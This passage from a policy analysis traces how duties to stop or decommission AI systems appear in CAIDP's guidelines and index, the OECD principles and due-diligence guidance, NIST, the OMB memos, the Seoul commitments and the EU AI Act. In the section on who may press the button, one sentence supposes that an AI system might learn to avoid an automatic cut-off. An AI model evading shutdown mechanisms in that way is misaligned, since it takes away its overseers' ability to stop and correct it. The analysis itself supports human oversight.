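CAIDP also puts pressure on governments through a yearly index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*. The first edition (2020) assessed 30 countries against standards taken from international texts such as the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to slides by Rotenberg, Germany came first with 10.5 points and Kazakhstan last with 2.5.

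For CAIDP's index, researchers answer 12 questions about each country with yes, partially or no, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023). The half points in the first edition suggest that "partially" is worth half a "yes". CAIDP sorts the countries into five tiers. Rotenberg's *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026) reports that the index covered 90 countries by 2026, with Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in the top tier and the United States in the third.

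The 12 metrics Rotenberg listed include neither termination nor adoption of the Universal Guidelines. Two metrics cover endorsing and implementing the OECD principles. The others cover subjects such as human rights, public participation, an independent AI agency, algorithmic transparency and the Council of Europe's treaty. A country could therefore get full marks without any law on shutting down AI systems. It might indirectly earn some credit for carrying out the OECD's current wording on overriding and decommissioning systems, but that wording is a small part of what the implementation metric covers.

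In its policy recommendations to governments, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) called for human oversight throughout an AI system's life, "including a Termination Obligation". But a government that ignores this advice loses no points in CAIDP's scoring. CAIDP says it scores verifiable government actions, and a metric on termination might result in a "no" for many governments. The metric would still be useful because it would show every year how few governments had acted.

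The scores also depend on what CAIDP counts as support. In May 2026 Rotenberg wrote that 45 countries had signed or ratified the Council of Europe's treaty, but a month later the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories. He probably counted each EU member state separately, although the EU had signed as a single party.

### The five-year review

On 5 October 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) held a conference to review the guidelines' first five years. In its announcement, CAIDP stated that many of the principles "have been adopted in national law and international AI policy frameworks", but did not name the principles or the laws. It made this claim before the conference, which it promised would produce an assessment of progress.

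Six months earlier, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) had instead found that, among hundreds of ethical frameworks for AI, only the OECD principles, which the G20 had also endorsed, had significantly shaped national policies and practices. Both statements can be true if ideas from the guidelines reached governments through the OECD. Transparency could have reached them this way, but termination and the ban on unitary scoring could not, because the OECD left both out of its principles in 2019.

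The review named two issues that had emerged since 2018, sustainability and gender equity. The guidelines have no principle on the energy or materials that AI uses, whereas the OECD's 2019 text already mentioned the natural environment. The gap on gender is smaller, since the fairness obligation covers discrimination against women and EPIC had applied it to hiring and pay in its submission to the NSF. A separate principle on gender could cover other matters, such as who gets to design AI systems. The announcement did not mention the lack of progress on termination.

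CAIDP also reopened the guidelines for signature. More than 110 individuals had signed by 17 November, at least 15 of whom gave CAIDP as their affiliation. One new signatory was Wonki Min, who had chaired the OECD expert group in 2018 and 2019. His support suggests that he saw no conflict between the OECD principles and the stricter guidelines. But he signed as an individual after leaving government, so it does not show what he or Korea wanted at the OECD.

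### Testing the claim on transparency

The right to transparency is a good test of CAIDP's claim because similar rules are now common. In 2020, for example, the FTC advised that companies using algorithms to assign risk scores to consumers should disclose the key factors behind each score, in order of importance. The Universal Guidelines, published 18 months earlier, also require access to the factors behind a decision.

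The right to transparency is older than the guidelines. In its submission to the NSF, EPIC traced it to US laws of the 1970s, starting with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. US credit law already required companies to tell consumers which key factors had lowered their credit scores. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect five months before the launch of the guidelines, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Since lawmakers could have copied a transparency rule from any of these laws, CAIDP can fairly say that governments accept the principle, but not that they took it from the guidelines.

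### The fate of the ban on unitary scoring

The ban on unitary scoring is a better test because data protection law had no close equivalent. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some social scoring. The prohibition covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

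The guidelines prohibit a national government from keeping a general-purpose score, even if the score harms no one. The two rules lead to different results in several cases.

| Case | Universal Guidelines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A national government keeps one general score on every resident but has not used it against anyone | Prohibited | Probably allowed |
| A passport office turns people down because of their score for benefit fraud | Unclear, since the score has only two uses | Probably prohibited |
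| A city scores residents' behaviour and denies public housing to those who return library books late | Not covered | Prohibited |
| An insurer raises prices for customers because of unrelated details of their social lives | Not covered | Probably prohibited |

The EU rule is broader because it also covers companies and local authorities. But the guidelines are stricter on national governments, since they would stop a ministry from even building the score.

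The two texts clearly have similar purposes, but evidence that one influenced the other is missing. The EU did not adopt the coalition's unusual term, "unitary scoring", or its test of a general-purpose score. CAIDP's review cited no EU document that credits the guidelines. Buttarelli, their most senior supporter in the EU institutions, died in 2019, almost two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Both texts could instead have been written in response to China's social credit experiments, which were already well known in Europe.

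Before the AI Act became law, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics also advised that AI systems "should not" be used for social scoring. A CAIDP press release reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index* (2022) announced that the recommendation had "banned" the practice. That word is too strong, because the recommendation is not legally binding.

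The idea of banning social scoring has since spread beyond Europe. Kazakhstan, which came last in CAIDP's first index, has had an AI law since January 2026 that prohibits AI systems from enabling social scoring. Comparitech's *AI legislation* describes the law as broadly aligned with the principles of the EU's AI Act, so the EU is a more likely source of the ban than the coalition.

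## How shutdown language entered the OECD principles, 2023–2026

For five years the OECD AI Principles had no rule about shutting a system down. On 3 May 2024 ministers from the member countries added one as paragraph (b) of principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. Under this paragraph, mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate," so that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they behave in undesired ways or could cause undue harm.

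Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, counted only three new provisions in the update, the shutdown paragraph and two on false information. The OECD (2024) listed the shutdown paragraph first among the changes in its press release.

### The drafting record

The OECD revised the principles in two stages, and the first did not change principle 1.4. The committee on digital policy approved a new definition of an "AI system" on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit between those dates, on 1 and 2 November.

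The second stage began because the OECD Council had asked in 2019 for a report on the principles within five years. In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the government delegates on its AI working party, who also prepared the report and the changes to the text. The committee approved the revised Recommendation on 4 April 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper written so that the EU could sign up at the same meeting. The report to ministers is dated 24 April, nine days before adoption.

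The 41-page report mentions loss of control once, in paragraph 51, where the OECD pointed to discussions on the risk of "humans losing control over AI systems". This risk was a key topic at the UK summit and at the summits then planned in Korea and France. In light of these discussions, the OECD suggested that principle 1.4 "could include" a reference to mechanisms for overriding, repairing or decommissioning AI systems. The only source it cited was the Bletchley Declaration, which the countries at the UK summit had issued.

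The word "could" in paragraph 51 is slightly misleading, since the committee had approved the revised text twenty days earlier. The paragraph is as much a justification of that decision as a proposal. It is still the best evidence of the clause's origin, because ministers received this explanation before they adopted the text.

The report's wording also differs from the final version. Paragraph 51 has neither "as appropriate" nor "safely". Paragraph 52 is blunter and refers to mechanisms "to retire" such systems, without mentioning overriding or repairing them. The qualifiers may already have been in the text of 4 April, and the report may only have paraphrased it, so these differences don't show that governments softened the clause in the last nine days. The European Commission attached the revised Recommendation to a note of 19 April, and comparing that annex with the adopted text would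 settle the question.

Governments' answers to the questionnaire give little sign that loss of control worried them. Most respondents named disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI, and most also named bias and safety. The OECD's summary of the answers on risks does not mention loss of control. However, its chart of the risks is based on only seven respondents, while the principles had 46 adherents. Respondents did consider aligning AI systems' objectives with human values an important policy priority, and one government wanted more work on whether the principles could deal with the most advanced systems.

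A blog post from the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* is hard to reconcile with paragraph 51. According to the post, the principles address "tangible AI risks", such as misuse and privacy violations, "rather than hypothetical scenarios". In 2024 many officials would have put loss of control in the second group. The post carries a disclaimer that it gives only its authors' opinions, but the wording of Principle 1.4(b), which refers to harm and undesired behaviour and never to control, suggests how both accounts could be true. A government that found the summit's fears far-fetched could accept the clause as a sensible rule about faulty software, which probably made consensus easier.

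### The clause and the termination obligation

The two texts differ on almost every point.

| Element | Termination obligation (2018) | Principle 1.4(b) (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | "Affirmative obligation" | "Should", in a non-binding text |
| Who must act | The institution that established the system | Nobody named |
| Condition | Human control is no longer possible | The system risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour |
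| What the text requires | Termination | Mechanisms to override, repair and/or decommission |
| Qualifiers | None | "As appropriate", "safely", "as needed" |

Principle 1.4 does not say who has the duty, partly because of an accident of editing. In 2019 two of its three paragraphs began with what AI actors should do, but the revision moved both to principle 1.5, on accountability. The opening of the section helps fill the gap by calling on all AI actors to implement the principles "according to their respective roles". In the earlier example of the city pumps, those actors would include the water company, the software firm and perhaps the cloud provider, but the text does not settle how they would share the work. Principle 1.5 now encourages AI actors to cooperate with their suppliers, which would help if only the cloud provider could cut off the servers.

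The OECD's condition is much broader than the coalition's. The company's pump software already shows undesired behaviour on the Monday, when it rejects one command in ten, but the termination obligation doesn't apply until the Friday, when it rejects them all. A chatbot that insults customers also shows undesired behaviour, and nobody would want a rule that required its termination every time. The broad condition is workable because it determines only which situations the mechanisms must be able to handle.

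"And/or" is the weakest part of the clause, because a company that could repair its software but had no way to disconnect it might argue that one of the three mechanisms was enough. The better reading is that "as needed" rules this out, because decommissioning is needed once an override and a repair have both failed, so a company should have prepared for it.

The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the clause more, because it lets a company decide that it needs no mechanism. The clause does not distinguish between a spelling checker, for which that decision is reasonable, and a system that controls a water supply, for which it is dangerous.

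The word "safely" in the OECD clause improves on the coalition's text because it allows for an orderly shutdown. The coalition's termination obligation makes no exception even for a hospital using the system in the middle of an operation. But the OECD clause sets no deadline, so a company could use "safely" as an excuse for delay.

Principle 1.4(b) creates a non-binding duty to be able to stop an AI system. A company that had a working off switch but did not use it would be more likely to breach paragraph (a), which covers unreasonable safety and security risks, than (b). The OECD asks readers to consider the principles "as a whole", and together the two paragraphs come close to a duty to stop, but the company still judges for itself which risks are unreasonable.

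A smaller change supports this combined reading. The definition of an AI system's life cycle, which in 2019 mentioned retirement only as a possible decision, now lists "retire/decommission" as a phase. Under principle 1.5, AI actors should manage risks in each phase, so they should now consider the risks of decommissioning too, such as leaving a city with no one who can run its pumps by hand. The OECD regarded the new definition as clearer but the same in substance, so it probably did not intend a new duty.

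The committee must report to the Council again by May 2029, within five years of the revision. That report is the next scheduled opportunity for governments to strengthen the clause.

### Who or what may press the button

The OECD publishes the Recommendation with background material, including a summary of the 2024 changes. The summary says the new clause is meant to ensure that AI systems can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned safely "by human interaction", a phrase that is not in the principle. The document's opening notice states that this material does not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries, so the phrase has much less authority than the text the ministers adopted.

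The difference would have mattered at the stockbroker Knight Capital, where one trading group's strategies switched themselves off when they passed a set limit. Such an automatic cut-off satisfies the principle but isn't human interaction. Japan's experts had gone further in 2017 and accepted that another trustworthy AI system might apply the countermeasures.

The summary is closer to the coalition's concern with human control, but the adopted wording is more practical. People can be too slow to stop a system that makes thousands of trades a minute. An automatic cut-off can also fail, or the AI system might learn to avoid it, so a careful operator would install both an automatic cut-off and a manual switch. The principle permits this combination but does not call for it.

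### Three explanations for the wording

The first possible explanation is that the coalition's campaign eventually worked. The coalition certainly had the opportunity, since Rotenberg had asked OECD countries to endorse the guidelines, as EPIC reported, and CSISAC's steering committee had access to drafts.

But the OECD gave the coalition no credit. Its report to ministers does not mention the Universal Guidelines, The Public Voice, EPIC, CAIDP or CSISAC, though it does name two other advocacy groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF, as members of a partnership with technology companies. The press release credits no civil-society group.

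CSISAC and CAIDP do not appear to have publicly credited the guidelines with the clause. CAIDP's listed statements include comments to the OECD on AI risks, but these date from 1 October 2024, five months after the adoption. The silence is significant because both groups had good reason to publicize a clause on decommissioning. CSISAC had claimed a key role in the 2019 principles on the day they came out, and CAIDP had announced in 2023 that governments had adopted many of the guidelines. The OECD's disclosure rules might explain CSISAC's silence, although they had not stopped it from claiming credit in 2019.

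The wording is also evidence against the coalition's influence on the revision. Principle 1.4(b) contains neither "terminate" nor "human control". The same revision also removed principle 1.2's reference to human determination, which was the strongest sign of the coalition's influence on the 2019 text. If the coalition's advocates had shaped the revision, they would probably have tried to keep their own phrase.

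The safety debate of 2023 better explains the timing. The OECD made the connection in paragraph 51, and without that debate it would be hard to explain why governments accepted in 2024 what they had left out in 2019. But the summit does not explain the wording, since a debate about humans losing control could just as easily have produced a clause that mentioned control.

The shutdown language may have come from existing government texts. Japan's 2017 draft mentioned repair alongside shutdown, as the OECD clause does, but the coalition never did. The OECD's 2024 report included Japan's AI research and development guidelines among national texts largely aligned with its principles.

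The United States had similar language in a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. Neither text matches principle 1.4(b) word for word, but both are closer to it than the termination obligation is. The OECD report cites the NIST framework several times and notes that NIST already used the simpler kind of life cycle definition that the report proposes.

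The most likely account combines the last two explanations. The summit gave governments a reason to add a shutdown clause, and the drafters could use existing government texts as a model. The coalition may have helped indirectly by raising the issue of human control at the OECD years earlier, but nothing in the public record of the revision shows this.

The working party's drafts from before 4 April 2024 would be much better evidence, especially if they record who proposed each change. A draft of the clause from before November 2023 would suggest the summit was only a convenient justification. If CSISAC's written comments contained the sentence before any government's did, the coalition would deserve the credit after all. A delegation's note that referred to the Japanese or American text would support the third explanation. The OECD marked even the final report "For Official Use", but the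 Austrian Federal Chancellery has put a copy on its website, so some of the earlier papers may also become public.

### From the clause to company practice

In 2024 some governments told the OECD that its principles were difficult to put into practice. The OECD has since written much more detailed advice for companies, the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives the guidance's publication date as 19 February 2026. The OECD says that all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

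The guidance is meant to help companies follow both the AI principles and the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a voluntary code of conduct that dates from 1976. In the foreword, the OECD (2026) acknowledges feedback from CSISAC, the trade unions, business and OECD Watch, which represents civil society in the OECD's work on corporate conduct. The foreword does not describe what any group asked for.

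Due diligence here means looking for and dealing with the harm a business might cause. The OECD divides the process into six steps, and the third begins with an instruction to "cease activities that are causing or contributing to adverse impacts". Each company assesses its own involvement, just as an institution decides for itself whether the termination obligation applies. The OECD took this step from its 2018 guidance for companies in every industry. The same reasoning by which a factory should stop polluting a river now applies to a company whose AI system harms people.

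The OECD comes closest to a duty to stop later in the same step, in its advice to companies that develop, deploy or operate AI. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, the OECD considers it "important to cease development and deployment" responsibly until the company can sufficiently manage the risks. Unlike principle 1.4(b), this advice is addressed to an identifiable group and calls for an actual stop.

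The advice would sometimes apply before the termination obligation. Suppose the water company's engineers realise on the Wednesday that the software is about to put too much chlorine in the water. Under the advice, the company should stop using the software at once, even though the operators can still get some commands through. The coalition's draft of 9 October 2018 also covered an expected loss of control.

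In other cases the OECD's stop would apply later or not at all. If the software ignored every command but the water stayed clean, the company could argue that no significant harm was imminent. The coalition would still have required termination, reasonably assuming that software beyond human control may not stay harmless. The OECD's stop is also temporary by default, because the company may resume once it can manage the risks.

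The advice has a weak status even within a voluntary text. It appears among the "practical examples", which the OECD does not intend as an exhaustive checklist or expect to suit every situation. Companies may also weigh a measure against the benefits of using the system. If an activity is hard to stop, for instance because of a long-term contract or a government service that depends on it, the OECD suggests drawing up a roadmap for ending it. A roadmap makes sense for replacing a biased recruitment tool across twenty countries, but it would be a serious loophole if applied to pump software that nobody controls.

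The guidance is stronger on preparation. It repeats NIST's phrase about mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system, and it describes a response plan that a company should have before deployment. The plan could set out:

- the situations that call for a correction, and the signs that would reveal them
- the members of the response team and the decisions each of them may take
- how far to automate those decisions
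- how far the procedures are binding

The last item matters because the water company has an incentive to put off a costly shutdown. If it has committed in advance to disconnecting the software after five rejected commands in an hour, a manager can't easily decide to wait for a sixth.

After a suspension, the OECD recommends extensive testing and "a high bar" for putting a model back into use if it has proved capable of causing harm. If no sufficiently robust fix exists, the company should consider alternatives such as decommissioning the model or coordinating with others in government and industry. The OECD adds that recovery may be impossible in extreme cases. These steps go partway towards withdrawal from service, which is the most reasonable reading of "terminate" in the coalition's text.

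The guidance also helps with a question the coalition left open, what the other companies in the supply chain should do. Each should do its part and not shift its responsibility to others. A supplier can pressure a customer by restricting services the AI system needs, such as updates or servers. If the water company refused to act, the cloud provider would have a reason to threaten to cut it off. But the OECD also asks companies to consider the harm ending a business relationship could do, and a sudden cut-off could leave the city without water.

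### OECD Watch's criticism

OECD Watch had campaigned for two years with trade unions and other civil-society groups for the strongest possible text. It was disappointed with the result, mainly because the guidance does not set out the many ways AI can harm people and the environment. Petterson reports that TUAC made a similar complaint and called the approach "risk-agnostic".

OECD Watch did not comment on the shutdown provisions, but its criticism is relevant to them. A company that should stop when severe harm is occurring needs to know what counts as severe harm. Poisoned water obviously counts, but it is less clear whether the term covers a scheduling system that gradually deprives thousands of workers of their rest breaks, and a company that profits from the system is likely to decide that it doesn't. The OECD planned an online tool for mid-2026 to help companies understand AI risks,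 according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from the Australian government's contact point for the multinational guidelines (AusNCP). OECD Watch wanted the OECD's online examples to concentrate on the leading risks.

OECD Watch also objected that the guidance does not address governments as users of AI, including repressive ones that might misuse it. This is a large gap compared with the termination obligation, which covers both public and private institutions. Under the coalition's text, the agency that scores 100,000 housing benefit claims would have to terminate its system if it lost control of it. The OECD's advice on ceasing harmful activity is for enterprises, so it would cover the agency's software supplier but not the agency.

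Despite these objections, OECD Watch considered the guidance useful and recommended that campaigners cite it in complaints against companies. Countries that adhere to the multinational guidelines run national contact points, which receive such complaints and can offer mediation. A contact point could ask a company why it kept a harmful system running, but cannot order a shutdown.

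## Shutdown duties in other official texts, 2021–2025

Besides the OECD, a United Nations agency, the US government, the European Union, the Council of Europe and the legislatures of California and Montana produced texts that bear on stopping AI systems between 2021 and 2025, and a group of AI companies made promises. None of these texts requires an institution to terminate an AI system because humans can no longer control it. Most call for action when a system breaks a rule or becomes too risky. That can also lead to termination, often sooner, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever runs the system.

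### Voluntary standards from UNESCO and NIST

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI on 23 November 2021. It asked its member states to apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis" (UNESCO, 2021), so the text is soft law, like the OECD principles. The Recommendation also offers guidance to everyone else involved in an AI system's life cycle, from programmers to end-users.

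UNESCO lists "termination" as the last stage of an AI system's life cycle and wants people to consider ethical questions at every stage, but its principles do not specify when to terminate a system. UNESCO accepts that people may choose to rely on an AI system because it works well, and holds that the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains a human one. This does not cover cases where people lose control unintentionally.

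UNESCO comes closest to a shutdown rule in its advice on government. It says states and public authorities should assess existing and proposed AI systems, and prohibit the use of any that would violate the state's human rights obligations. The agency that scores 100,000 housing benefit claims should then stop using its software if it found that the software discriminated against foreigners. This advice would not apply if the software did not respond to its operators' commands but treated every claimant fairly.

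UNESCO's text is closer to the coalition's in vocabulary than in rules. One of its principles is titled "Human oversight and determination", and it calls for "final human determination" in decisions that are hard to reverse or concern life and death. The coalition wrote of human determination in 2018 and the OECD did in 2019, so UNESCO could have taken the phrase from either. In the coalition's text, the phrase belongs to the second guideline, not the twelfth.

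The OECD took its phrase about mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for these mechanisms to be "in place and applied" and for staff to know who is responsible for them. A company that never used its off switch would fall short of this standard but could still satisfy principle 1.4(b) of the OECD's text.

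NIST's trigger is performance or outcomes "inconsistent with intended use". The water company's pump software in the earlier example would meet that description on the Monday, when it starts to reject one command in ten. It would be enough for the company to supersede the software with manual control for a few hours, without deactivating it. NIST also wants organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, and to show that a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. It also wants them to measure how quickly people respond to a failure, a measure on which Knight Capital, the broker that needed 45 minutes to stop its faulty trading system, would have done badly.

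Elsewhere in the framework, NIST goes further and says that if a system's risks are unacceptable, its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risks. The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies has very similar wording, so its strongest advice on stopping probably came from NIST and not from the coalition.

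The example of catastrophic risk is the most relevant to loss of control because it doesn't require harm to be imminent. Software that nobody can direct might be a catastrophic risk if it runs a city's water supply, even while the water is still clean. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, unless a law or industry rule already sets the limit. Organisations can also choose which parts of the framework to follow. NIST is revising the framework, according to its website.

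EPIC sent NIST comments on a draft of the Risk Management Framework in 2022. Its digest of the framework's suggested actions, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, includes having protocols, resources and metrics for decisions to deactivate a system. EPIC soon cited the framework as a precedent when the US government wrote binding rules for itself.

### A duty to stop for federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) carries out the president's policies for the internal running of the US government. On 28 March 2024 it issued a memo to federal agencies, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10. Under the heading "Termination of Non-Compliant AI", the memo gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices or stop using any AI that did not comply with them.

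The rule applied to AI with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, however simple the software. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that the definition covers even basic statistical models, which agencies sometimes use for important decisions. A federal agency with a fraud score like the one in our housing example could not have avoided the rule by arguing that its software was just a formula.

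An agency had to do several things before it used such a system:

- assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data, and not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks
- test it in conditions as close as possible to real use
- have an office that had not been directly involved in developing it review the results

While the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, have people review it at least once a year and train its operators. The agency also had to identify which of the AI's decisions needed extra human oversight. Where a person could not step in quickly enough, the system needed a fail-safe that minimised the risk of significant harm.

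An agency that neglected these practices had to stop using the system until it complied. M-24-10 also required an agency to stop using AI "as soon as is practicable" if the risks to rights or safety exceeded an acceptable level and the agency could not reduce them enough. This duty could apply even to an agency that had completed all its paperwork. Similar rules applied to unlawful discrimination that an agency could not adequately mitigate.

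OMB's memo mentions AI that controls water treatment as an example of a system for which an agency should consider the people living nearby. If a federal agency ran the waterworks, it would have to reduce the risk on the Wednesday, when the software rejects half of all commands, perhaps by posting staff at the valves. If that was not enough, it would have to stop using the software, two days before the termination obligation applied.

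By Friday, the software rejects every command. The agency can no longer ensure that a human can intervene, so unless a fail-safe takes over, it also breaches the minimum practices and must stop using the software for that reason. M-24-10 never mentions loss of control as a ground for terminating a system, but an agency that lost control of an important system would probably have had to stop using it anyway.

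In a footnote to the memo, OMB also addressed the objection that a sudden shutdown can hurt people who depend on the system. It made agencies responsible for decommissioning existing AI safely, "without significant disruptions to essential government functions". That is more sensible than the coalition's absolute wording, although OMB set no deadline for an orderly shutdown.

The rules did not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that was part of a national security system. Other agencies could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. Each agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

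The last exception is the most worrying because the more an agency depends on a system, the easier it is to argue that switching it off would impede critical operations. An agency could therefore seek a waiver for the system that it would be most dangerous to lose control of. As safeguards, the officer had to decide in writing after a risk assessment, could not delegate the decision, and had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency normally also had to publish a summary of the waiver and its justification.

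### What EPIC asked OMB for

OMB had published a draft of the memo on 1 November 2023 and invited comments. It received 208 submissions, according to its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). EPIC sent one on 5 December, the last day for comments, with a section on "decommissioning noncompliant AI".

This was the best opportunity EPIC had had to turn the termination obligation into a binding rule. The text would bind a very large institution, and its authors already accepted that an agency should sometimes have to stop using AI. Yet in that section EPIC did not ask for a duty to terminate systems beyond human control. EPIC "strongly supports" the duty that was already in the draft, which depended on unacceptable risk, and asked OMB to expand it in three ways:

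- a minimum acceptable level for all federal AI
- independent reviews to find systems that agencies should decommission
- a blacklist of decommissioned systems, shared between agencies

EPIC supported the duty by citing the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, NIST's framework, recent Federal Trade Commission cases and a paper by Amazon researchers on removing the influence of particular data from a model. It did not cite the Universal Guidelines there.

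EPIC probably saw no need to, because its comments are mostly about software that makes wrong or unfair decisions about people. A duty based on risk covers such software much better than one based on lost control. In its 2018 submission to the National Science Foundation, EPIC had stretched the termination obligation to cover biased hiring systems, but it could ask OMB for that result directly.

The final memo set no common minimum level and created no blacklist. It required each agency to have its systems reviewed periodically by an internal authority that had not developed or operated them, which is a weaker check than an outside body that looks for systems to shut down.

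The duty became stricter between the draft and the final memo. The draft, as EPIC quoted it, required an agency to stop where "mitigation is not practicable". An agency that could take some practicable step, even a weak one, might have argued that it could continue. Under the final wording, the duty depends on whether the mitigation reduces the risk enough. EPIC had not asked for this change in its section on decommissioning, so there is little reason to credit EPIC with it.

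EPIC did ask OMB to prohibit social scoring, emotion recognition and some other uses, or at least to presume that they broke the rules. This request was close to another of the Universal Guidelines, the ban on unitary scoring. OMB declined to ban particular uses and replied that agencies already had to avoid AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

EPIC's most practical suggestion for making shutdown possible was in the part of its comments on buying AI. It had reviewed 621 government contracts for AI and found several that gave the supplier complete control over the system's operation. An agency with such a contract may be unable to change how it uses the AI without paying to end the contract and signing a new one. EPIC gave the example of Michigan, which had to abandon a $47 million system for unemployment benefits after litigation revealed thousands of false accusations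 of fraud, and then paid $59 million for a replacement. EPIC wanted contracts to include an end date and a procedure for transferring ownership to the agency, so that agencies would keep enough control to follow OMB's rules.

One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using AI systems. In its reply to the comments, OMB cited two laws, from 2020 and 2022, and its older authority over the government's information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to make an agency's budget depend on compliance, but OMB refused to promise this in advance. OMB also clarified that agencies did not have to terminate a system merely because the public disliked it. Its discussion of risk management mentions no proposal for a duty that would begin when humans lost control of a system.

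In *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), published the day the final memo came out, EPIC welcomed the memo for advancing practices that EPIC had championed, such as impact assessments before deployment. That claim is fair, and more modest than saying that OMB had adopted the guidelines.

### The rule survives a change of government

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and ordered a new policy on AI. In March, EPIC and more than a dozen other groups asked OMB to keep the minimum practices and the public inventories of government AI, according to EPIC (2025). On 3 April, OMB replaced memo M-24-10 with M-25-21.

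The new administration had different priorities, but its memo still required agencies to meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI, as Friedler and Selbst found when they compared the two memos. The new memo merged the categories of AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave less weight to bias and equity. It also dropped some uses from the list that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the protection of elections and many uses in education.

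Friedler helped to write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and contributed to the first memo, so she has an interest in its legacy. But anyone can check the two texts, and the rule's survival is impressive. Friedler and Selbst attribute it partly to the needs of government, since an agency can do little with broad principles until somebody turns them into instructions its staff can follow. The coalition's letter may have helped, but its request to keep an existing rule is weak evidence that the letter caused the rule to stay.

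Friedler and Selbst trace the first memo's safeguards to about a decade of work by civil society, academics and industry, which led to the *Blueprint* and then the memo. EPIC was part of that effort, so its influence on the memo was probably real but diffuse, and it concerned civil rights more than human control.

### The companies' promises at Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI. No large AI company signed the Universal Guidelines in 2018.

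Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The promise is strong as written, because a company might have to give up its most valuable product to keep it.

The companies set the thresholds themselves and can choose whether to include one for loss of control. No public authority can enforce the commitments as such. The commitments are clearer about models that a company has not yet released. A company that discovered an intolerable risk in a model with millions of users ought to withdraw it, since running a model is a form of deploying it, but the commitments do not describe a withdrawal.

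### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the only text here that contains all three kinds of shutdown rule. These rules apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, for deciding who receives public benefits and for the safe operation of water supplies. Both of our running examples could therefore fall under the Act.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

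Under Article 20, a supplier that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". The supplier must act, but stopping the system is only one of its options. If it could fix the fault quickly, it would normally be allowed to do that instead. This is reasonable when the fault is a missing document, but much less reassuring when the software is ignoring its operators.

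Together, the two articles come close to covering lost control. Suppose the water company presses the stop button and nothing happens. The system arguably no longer meets Article 14, so under Article 20 the software firm has to act at once. If it can't restore control, its only options are to withdraw, disable or recall the system. A supplier could object that Article 14 is about design and that the button worked on the day of delivery, but the button's failure in use suggests a flaw in the design.

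Article 26 gives the water company a more direct duty. If the company has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It cannot repair the system instead of suspending use. Regulators can also order a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

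Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates: 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. The delay gives companies time to wait for technical standards, but the strongest statutory shutdown rules in this comparison will therefore not apply for another year or more.

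### A treaty clause on bans

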